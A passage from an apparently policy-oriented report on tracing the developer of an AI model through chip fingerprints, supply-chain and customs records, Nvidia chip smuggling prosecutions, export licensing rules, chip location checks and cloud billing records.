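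*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2025) describes a way to identify the type of chip and software running a model from its inputs and outputs, which could help police who can reach the model only through a website. In tests with full access to the model, the method told chips apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Without that access, its accuracy was at best about three times that of guessing. The results apply only to the chips running the model now, which may belong to a hosting company that had no part in training it.

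Rounding differences also make it harder to prove who trained a model by repeating the run. If police found a suspect's training data and settings, the most direct test would be to train the model again and check whether the weights match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that differences between chip types prevent an exact repetition. It proposes training with more digits than necessary, rounding the intermediate results and giving the rounding decisions to whoever repeats the run. This produced exact copies across three types of Nvidia graphics card. But the original developer has to record the rounding decisions, which somebody hiding a run would not do. The larger of the two test models also had 117 million weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3.

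### Recognising the seed

The starting values also help show which models are related. Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, for example, began from the same seed. A shared seed is stronger evidence when the number is unusual. Many engineers use 42 out of habit, so two unrelated models could both have it.

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for common origin that works without recovering the seed. It relies on biases that a model has even before training. When they fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model, about 20% of the tokens in its vocabulary accounted for 80% of its predictions, and which tokens it favoured depended on the seed. After training, the correlation between a model's biases and those it started with was only about 0.006, but this was consistently higher than the correlation between unrelated models.

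The test compares a known model with a suspect one:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs, and find the outputs to which each gives the lowest average scores.
2. Keep the outputs that are on both lists.
3. For each of these outputs, check whether the inputs that raise its score in one model also tend to raise it in the other.
4. Compare the resulting correlations with those from random numbers. A difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time counts as common origin.

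Tong and colleagues ran this test on models that they had started from four different seeds. Pairs with different seeds gave p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated) between 0.21 and 0.68, so the test correctly found no link. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version gave p-values from 0.007 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. On a benchmark of 58 models that included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of others, the test did about as well as the best existing method, which was nearly perfect.

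The 1% threshold is too loose for tracing. Police who compared the hospital model with 100 published models would get one false match on average. They would need a much lower p-value, which the test can reach when it uses the model's internal values as well as its final scores.

SeedPrints has a different use from DePue's method. It can link an unclaimed model to another model trained from the same starting point, such as an earlier release by a known company or a checkpoint on a seized disk, but it gives no information about the chips. The tester feeds random vectors directly into the models, bypassing their vocabularies, so investigators need the weights of both. They therefore cannot use SeedPrints to find a developer that has never published a model.

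### Location, ownership and the law

Even a perfect chip fingerprint would leave police with a very large number of possible developers. Developers in many countries lawfully use Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation, including SK Telecom, which trained A.X K2 on Blackwell B200s. A Blackwell trace is surprising only in a model from a country where the chips are hard to get, and police won't know the country if they don't know who made the model. A Hopper trace would exclude even fewer developers, because companies keep using their old chips after moving to newer ones. Ant Group released a Hopper model in August 2026 and a Blackwell one two months later.

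The fingerprint is also the same for every chip with a given core count, so it doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Their location matters to whether the four Chinese companies broke any law. Exporting Blackwells to China requires a US licence, and DePue knows of no report that the government has granted one. If the chips were in China, somebody probably broke the export rules to get them there, but renting chips abroad may have been lawful. In China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu gives the example of chips that sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

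*The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China's AI Workarounds* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Trump administration announced rules on 16 November 2026 meant to stop China from using embargoed Nvidia chips remotely. All six models came out before the announcement. A Blackwell trace in a future Chinese model would be stronger evidence of a breach, but investigators would still have to show that the run took place after the rules came into force.

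Darth Sahara's article quoted no reply from Nvidia or the four developers to the report. In December 2025, The Information had reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of chips smuggled into China. Nvidia said then that it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim seemed far-fetched, while DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. DePue's results do not contradict Nvidia, since DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad. To find out where the chips were, an investigator needs information from the people who sold and shipped them.

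## Following chips through sales and shipment records

An AI chip passes through several companies on its way to a data centre, and each keeps records of it for billing, quality control or customs. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker (foundry), makes the processors for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on silicon wafers. A packaging plant joins each processor to its memory and tests the result. A server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Aivres mounts the chips, usually eight to a server, or in racks of 72. Distributors and resellers may then trade the servers before a freight company takes them to their final site.

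| Step | Records | Who holds them | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafer counts, batch numbers, invoices to the chip's designer | TSMC, Nvidia | Taiwanese authorities; the US Commerce Department |
| Packaging and testing | Serial numbers, test results | Packaging firm, Nvidia | The same authorities |
| Server maker | List of the chips in each server, invoices, end-user statements | Server maker | Courts in its home country; the US Commerce Department |
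| Distributor or reseller | Purchase orders, invoices, end-user statements | The reseller and whoever supplied it | Local courts |
| Border | Export filings, customs entries, air waybills, licences | Customs offices, freight firms, licensing agencies | Each country's own police and customs |
| Final site | Delivery receipts, installation reports, warranty and support logs | Site operator, server maker, Nvidia | Courts where each of them is based |

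In an end-user statement, the buyer declares who will use the goods and where. An air waybill is the airline's receipt for the cargo. The server maker's list of chips is especially useful because it links serial numbers Nvidia knows to a customer Nvidia may never have dealt with.

The United States has the widest jurisdiction. Its export rules cover Nvidia's advanced chips even outside the country and require companies that handle them to keep records for five years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these rules, can demand the records, though a small reseller abroad may ignore the demand. American customs data are less complete because a server built in Taiwan can be flown directly to Malaysia without an export filing to US customs.

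An investigator who has a chip in hand can read its serial number and follow it from Nvidia to the server maker and then to the customer. The police in the hospital case have only the weights, which contain no serial number, so they would have to search sales records for deliveries of the right kind, size and date. For a model like Kimi K3, Will DePue estimated 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, which would fill 28 to 42 racks. A search for orders of that size would find Indosat's order of 32 racks, along with many innocent ones. Delivery dates would rule out some of these, because chips that arrived a month before a model's release could hardly have done a two-month training run. But the search would miss a developer who bought the racks in small lots or used a small part of a much larger site.

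### Counting missing chips

Stock-and-flow accounting can find chips that have dropped out of the records. For a company, the sum is:

- unexplained chips = chips delivered − chips counted on site − chips resold, returned or scrapped with a record

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had for example imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia had catalogued servers holding about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips is enough for about twenty clusters of the size DePue estimated for K3.

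Some of those chips may have been waiting to be installed. If Megaspeed imported chips at an even rate over thirty months and took three months to install each batch, nearly 14,000 would have been waiting at any time. Others may have been in places Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China is a range that starts at zero. The US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026 over suspected diversion, but the subtraction alone could not have justified that decision.

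Nobody catalogues the chips in a whole country, so investigators must rely on trade statistics, which are in dollars. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $4.877 billion of graphics processors in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The figures are Taiwanese government data that reached TrendForce through a post on X and a Taiwanese news site. The 2025 figure would be about 191,000 chips at the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed's imports cost, but only 92,000 at the $70,000 that DePue assumes for a Blackwell.

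The goods categories are also too broad. Taiwan's published figures for computer systems put cheap notebooks under the same customs heading as AI servers, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Reported totals also differ. Tom's Hardware gives Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 as $1.87 billion, while TrendForce gives $2.40 billion, and both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration. At $34,000 a chip, the difference is worth more than 15,000 chips, enough for seven clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

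Investigators can check trade statistics by comparing the exports one country records with the imports its trading partner records. Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 95,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price.

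Part of such a gap can arise without wrongdoing. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it to China through Singapore, China counts an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia may count an export to Singapore. Import values also include freight, but that could not explain a sixfold difference.

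Records of individual shipments are more informative because they name a sender and a receiver, but they cover much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found for Malaysia alone.

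Subtracting known deliveries from world production could show how many chips were smuggled, but the errors are too large for this to work. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a 3% error in the production figure would be as large as the smuggled total. Epoch AI instead scaled up from reported cases and the size of the Chinese resale market. Even the low end of its range would be enough for about 140 clusters the size of DeepSeek's, and Nvidia's sales records would not list the right owner for any of them.

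### A register of chips

If a register listed every chip's serial number, owner and location, and recorded every transfer, police could look up who had 2,000 Blackwell chips in a given month. Chips are easier to register than most goods because so few companies make them.

In Shavit's proposal, chip-producing countries would run such a register. It would be weakest on older chips, because hundreds of thousands were already in use in 2023 and Shavit accepted that governments might not be able to find them all. Their owners could use them for training runs that inspectors would never see, so the system could reliably detect only runs above a certain size. The problem has grown, because the world now has millions of AI chips.

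A later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with existing chips through a treaty led by the United States and China. Member states would require owners to report their chips, and would combine those reports with supply-chain records, intelligence, electricity data, surprise inspections and information from whistleblowers. They would move the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from production. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside those facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

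That limit is low enough to stop a large hidden run on one cluster. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 16 chips would need almost 19 years to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A developer would have to link 128 such groups to finish in 54 days, as DeepSeek did. If the register worked, police tracing a model of that size could concentrate on the monitored facilities and their users. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

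On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government was struggling to enforce US export rules because "we don't even know who are importing these chips". He asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With the list, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody had sent the chips elsewhere.

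A government's own customs records may not show who ends up with the chips, because a customs entry names an importer and a category of goods, and the importer may be a freight agent or a distributor. Malaysian regulators lack complete records of which data centres are Nvidia's customers. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips, but this creates a record only when the shipper applies. Malaysian officials intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

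### The five-country licence rule

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has needed a US licence, so the US government will soon know more about Malaysia's chip imports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the text of the rule, describes these countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell its chips to another company in Malaysia.

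The licence application is more useful for tracing than the licence itself, because the applicant has to tell BIS who is buying the chips, who will receive them and what they are for. BIS therefore has a record naming the customer before the chips ship, where earlier it might have had nothing. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States need no licence, but the exporter has to report the shipment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

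A developer could avoid Nvidia's sales records by designing its own chip and ordering it from a foundry. US rules presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry or packaging plant can show otherwise, and the new rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. Foundries must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, so a front company that ordered chips would leave more paperwork.

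BIS is taking public comments for sixty days after publication and can still change the rule's details. The first effect was a halt in deliveries. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia was holding back servers while it worked out how to comply. The rule creates no records for chips that arrived earlier, including the billions of dollars' worth that Malaysia imported in 2024 and 2025, so it will be of little help in investigating a model released in 2026.

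### Checking where a chip is

A licence specifies where a chip is supposed to go. To check whether it stayed there, someone has to inspect the site or query the chip.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the server is in Singapore and the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, as its owner claims, the distance is about 300 kilometres and the round trip could take as little as 3 milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, so it isn't in Shenzhen.

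Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is but not nearer, so an owner cannot fake a short delay without copying the key. But the check is imprecise, since a 10-millisecond response could come from either Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. It also doesn't show who is using the chip.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, could make such checks compulsory. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that pings are only one of about four options Commerce would choose among. Another is a periodic audit at the buyer's approved site. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips in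 time for it. The criticism is fair, since the bill doesn't require random dates or short notice.

An audit might still be more useful than a ping for tracing, because it would leave a dated list of the chips at a named site. Neither would help with a model trained in the United States, because the bill covers only chips that are exported or already abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Any added firmware (software built into a chip) can contain flaws, but the security objection applies less to the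 audit option, which need not change the chip.

Nvidia seems to think the checks are feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said the company could implement them, but never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software, but installing it was optional, and a developer with something to hide would not install it.

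The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's version would include it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If Congress passed the committee's text that month, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

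### Owners and users

Even complete shipment records end at a delivery address and don't show what the chips computed or for whom. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the results home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Every invoice and customs entry for those chips could have been accurate and still led only to a Malaysian data centre, so the engineers' flight bookings would have been more useful evidence.

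A rental can also change who uses the chips without creating a shipment record, as when Anthropic replaced xAI at Colossus 1. Someone working only from sales and delivery records would have kept attributing models trained there to xAI.

Second-hand sales often don't appear in the manufacturers' records. When a company replaces its Nvidia Hopper chips with newer Blackwells, it can sell the old ones to a broker, who may split them among several buyers. Nvidia and the server maker still have the first customer on file, and may learn of the new owner only if that owner asks for a repair or technical support. An owner who wants to stay unknown can avoid this by buying spare parts from another broker.

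Investigators could ask the first customer for its resale invoices, then ask the broker it sold to for the next set, and so on. This works as long as each seller kept its records and a court can compel it to produce them. It often fails in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, according to Epoch AI. Ordinary invoices may well exist there, but a foreign court has little power to make brokers produce them.

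## Smuggled chips and falsified records

Sales and shipment records lead to a chip's owner only if the people who filled them in told the truth. Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have charged several groups with falsifying such records to get restricted Nvidia chips into China. Investigators in these cases had bank records, seized goods and sometimes the defendants' messages and security-camera footage. Police in the hospital case would start with much less, so these cases are a good test of how far anyone can trace chips through falsified records.

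Most of the details come from indictments and criminal complaints, which contain accusations that prosecutors still have to prove. A guilty plea is better evidence because the defendant admits the offence in court, but it doesn't prove the case against anyone else.

### Payments that contradicted the paperwork

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors charged the four in November 2025. The group allegedly wrote fake contracts, lied about where the chips were going, and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Fortune (2025) reports from the indictment that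 the group found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and a second American company.

By January 2025 the group had allegedly exported 400 A100s, which belong to the generation before Hopper. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Even without bank records, an investigator with a list of buyers could have noticed that a real-estate company was buying AI chips. But one defendant allegedly supplied the group through an electronics company in Alabama, which would not stand out on such a list.

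Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Houston, involved much larger sums. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

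The Wire China (2026), a news magazine, examined the money behind the scheme. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards carrying 2,400 Nvidia chips. The matching amounts and short gap connect the two payments, though neither payment showed where the chips were going. The Wire China also found filings in which a Fortune Global supplier described the company as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. Shengda did not respond to questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after the magazine got in touch.

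Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. According to the complaint against Gong, intermediaries claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Prosecutors allege that Yuan and Gong conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and of an AI technology company in China.

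Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, under documents that named permissible buyers and destinations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes what is apparently the same case. Prosecutors said that the United States did not require licences for those two destinations at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left.

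Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. Shipping companies usually earn money by moving other people's goods, so paying for servers on that scale is odd.

Payments are harder to falsify than shipping papers, because a smuggler can write any destination on a form, while a bank keeps its own record of who sent the money. But the sender may be another intermediary. Fortune Global was one step closer to the buyer than Hao Global, but investigators would still have to find out whom it was buying for.

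### Servers that inspectors counted

Inspections are supposed to catch what the papers hide. In the Supermicro case, the sellers allegedly deceived the inspectors too.

A US indictment filed on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later accuses three men of conspiring to divert AI servers to China: Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Supermicro and signed papers naming itself as the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

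Prosecutors gave only one figure for the servers that reached China in this scheme, at least $510 million, and it covers only late April to mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the scheme's size is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025.

In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team visited the company's warehouse and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia at the time. An investigator using stock-and-flow accounting would have counted those servers as still in the warehouse. If all of them were replicas of eight-chip servers, the investigator would have missed about 16,900 chips, about eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

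Four months later, the US Commerce Department came to inspect. A recording from 18 December 2025, the eve of the visit, allegedly shows Sun and others moving serial-number stickers onto replicas. According to the indictment, Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Reading serial numbers off a box is therefore a weak check. Requiring each chip to sign a random number, as in the ping-based location checks, would have exposed the replicas because they could not sign it.

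The prosecutors' evidence includes encrypted messages in which the group discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff. Investigators may therefore know the delivery addresses, but they have not published them.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). There has been no trial, so any report of a conviction in this case can refer only to that plea. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and said publicly in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer'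 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, so a trial could still reveal who received the servers.

Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought a separate case in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which a company called Flying Tiger Technology had permission to buy. Forged documents listed all 130 at a facility in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*. But 74 reached China, and Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of the 74 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong.

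The prosecutors say company staff are supposed to make a site visit to anyone who buys more than eight such servers. But the nine people charged include an Nvidia manager, whom the prosecutors called the "key figure" in releasing the chips, and two people who had worked for Supermicro. If the charges are true, the customs officers were a better safeguard than the companies' own checks, perhaps because nobody at the companies could influence them.

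### The rack in Shanghai

Documents unrelated to exports can also reveal where chips are. In late 2026, Chinese loan filings listed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (a GB300 NVL72) in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Another record listed a GB200 server at the same site. Borrowers have to describe pledged equipment well enough for the lender to claim it, so these filings are likely to be accurate about the details a smuggler would hide.

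The Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. It traced the servers' serial numbers to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte had an export licence for Malaysia and does not know how the equipment got to Shanghai, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The start and end of the trail are therefore known, and the missing records are the Malaysian customer's. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) links the data centre to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

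Finding a rack does not identify its user. The filing shows who borrowed against it, and the borrower may rent the chips out.

### From smuggled chips to a model

| Case | Legal position | Furthest point that the public record reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa (Janford) | Four people charged in November 2025 | Unnamed customers in China |
| Houston (Gatekeeper) | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged | An unnamed AI technology company in China |
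| Supermicro | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large | Unnamed customers in China |
| Earthmade | Lui charged in September 2026 | The Chinese government, according to an FBI official |
| Keelung | Nine people charged in August 2026 | Unnamed customers in China |
| Shanghai rack | Company statements and loan filings | A data centre in Shanghai |

No training run or model appears in the public accounts of these cases. Prosecutors have little reason to look for one, because the offence is complete once the chips are exported without a licence, however they are used afterwards. Courts in the United States and Taiwan also cannot easily obtain records from data centres in China.

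The Houston case comes closest to identifying a developer, but the "AI technology company" in that case could be a firm that trains models, a cloud provider or a dealer. In the Earthmade case, the FBI official, Roman Rozhavsky, did not name an agency, and a government that buys servers may pass them to a university, a state company or the army.

The traces that Will DePue found in Chinese models don't point to the smuggled servers in particular. He found a core count of 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, which matches the B200s in the Supermicro indictment and the B300s in the Keelung case, but all other B200s and B300s have 148 cores too. To connect the smuggled servers to a model, investigators would need the delivery addresses, then the operator of each site, and finally the operator's records of who used the chips and when.

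Comparing chip counts with the compute a model needed can at least rule out some sets of chips as too small. DePue estimates 4.3 million chip-hours for Kimi K3, which would take the 72 chips in the Shanghai rack almost seven years. The 400 A100s from Tampa are also too few for a large modern run. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so those 400 chips would have needed well over two years to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The 2,400 chips in Hsu's Lenovo order could have pre-trained it in about 46 days, if they all went to one buyer and ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's.

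### How many smuggled chips there are

The documents mostly give dollar values, so estimates of the number of chips depend on the assumed price per chip. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, which is about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. Hsu's Lenovo order works out at about $23,000 per chip. For Supermicro, the table below uses the $34,000 average for Megaspeed's imports. The Keelung figure assumes eight chips per server.

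| Case | Goods | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, completed exports | 400 A100s | 400 |
| Houston, including attempts | $160 million | 6,900 |
| Supermicro, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 15,000 |
| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Keelung, servers that reached China | 74 servers | 590 |

Together these come to about 31,000 chips. If everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro had gone to China, the total would be about 90,000. Some of the chips are Blackwells, which cost about twice as much as Hoppers, so the price method counts each one as two chips. Blackwells also do more than twice the work of Hoppers, so the totals are roughly comparable to H100-equivalents.

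Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The five cases account for between 5% and 14% of the central figure. That gap is not evidence that the estimate is too high, since police rarely catch most smugglers. The cases cannot confirm the estimate either, because Epoch AI partly scaled it up from such cases.

The width of Epoch AI's range hardly matters for tracing, because Kimi K3's estimated 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, equivalent to roughly 4,000 to 7,000 H100s, are about 1% of its central figure and at most about 2% of its low end. The servers that allegedly left for China in those few weeks of 2025 would alone be enough for a run of that size.

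Police therefore could not clear a Chinese developer just because Nvidia and its distributors had never sold it enough chips. They might still clear some developers, because a conventional training run needs its chips in one place with fast connections between them, and smugglers often deliver to many buyers. The 74 Keelung servers, for example, took three routes and may have gone to different customers. But if they all went to one site, their 592 chips would outnumber the 512 B200s that SK Telecom budgeted for pre-training A.X K2.

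### Nvidia's checks and their critics

Nvidia's public position has changed. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three other people with trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia replied that its due diligence "works well" and that the accused had received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That may be true, but this case shows little about how many other smugglers get through.

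On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had never knowingly diverted its technology. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said the supply chain is too complicated to track and that the smuggling happens among "our customers' customers' customer".

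The Supermicro case partly supports this. Nvidia sold the chips to a server maker, which sold to a company in Southeast Asia, and the false papers were meant to deceive the server maker. But Gigabyte's search shows that a manufacturer can trace a server to its first buyer once someone reports the serial number, and in the Keelung case the alleged failure was inside Nvidia.

Huang also said that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that when Nvidia's staff tried to check Megaspeed, they "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips and was still investigating. The US Justice Department is also investigating. Huang has admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang that was not reported to Nvidia's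 board, so some senators doubt that Nvidia was strict enough with her company.

Before the hearing, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, as Dent (2026) wrote in October in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying to justify chip sales to China. Both remarks are from opening statements, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, so they are accusations, not committee findings.

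Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to Huang and the board. The officer will still depend on customers to let inspectors open the boxes and turn on the servers.

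## Cloud customer and billing records

The Shanghai loan filing led to a rack of chips but not to the people who use it. If the operator rents the chips out, it should have records of who those people are, because it has to bill them. In the hospital case, if the developer rented chips, police could skip the supply chain and ask cloud providers which customers had used enough chips in the right months.

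### What a provider keeps

A developer that needs thousands of connected chips for two months usually signs a contract reserving a fixed number at one site. Its engineers then work with the provider's to get the cluster running. This leaves many more records than renting a single server does.

| Record | What it can show about a training run | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who opened the account and who paid | Years, because of tax and accounting rules |
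| Contract for reserved chips | Number and type of chips, site, start and end dates | Years |
| Chip-hours billed | The most computing the customer could have used | Years, as part of the invoices |
| Job-scheduler logs | Start, end and size of each job | Whatever the scheduler's operator chooses |
| Network and storage traffic | Arrival of training data, regular saving of checkpoints, download of the finished weights | Totals for years if the bill lists them, details for weeks or months |
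| Support tickets | Faults, names of engineers, sometimes software settings | Depends on the provider |

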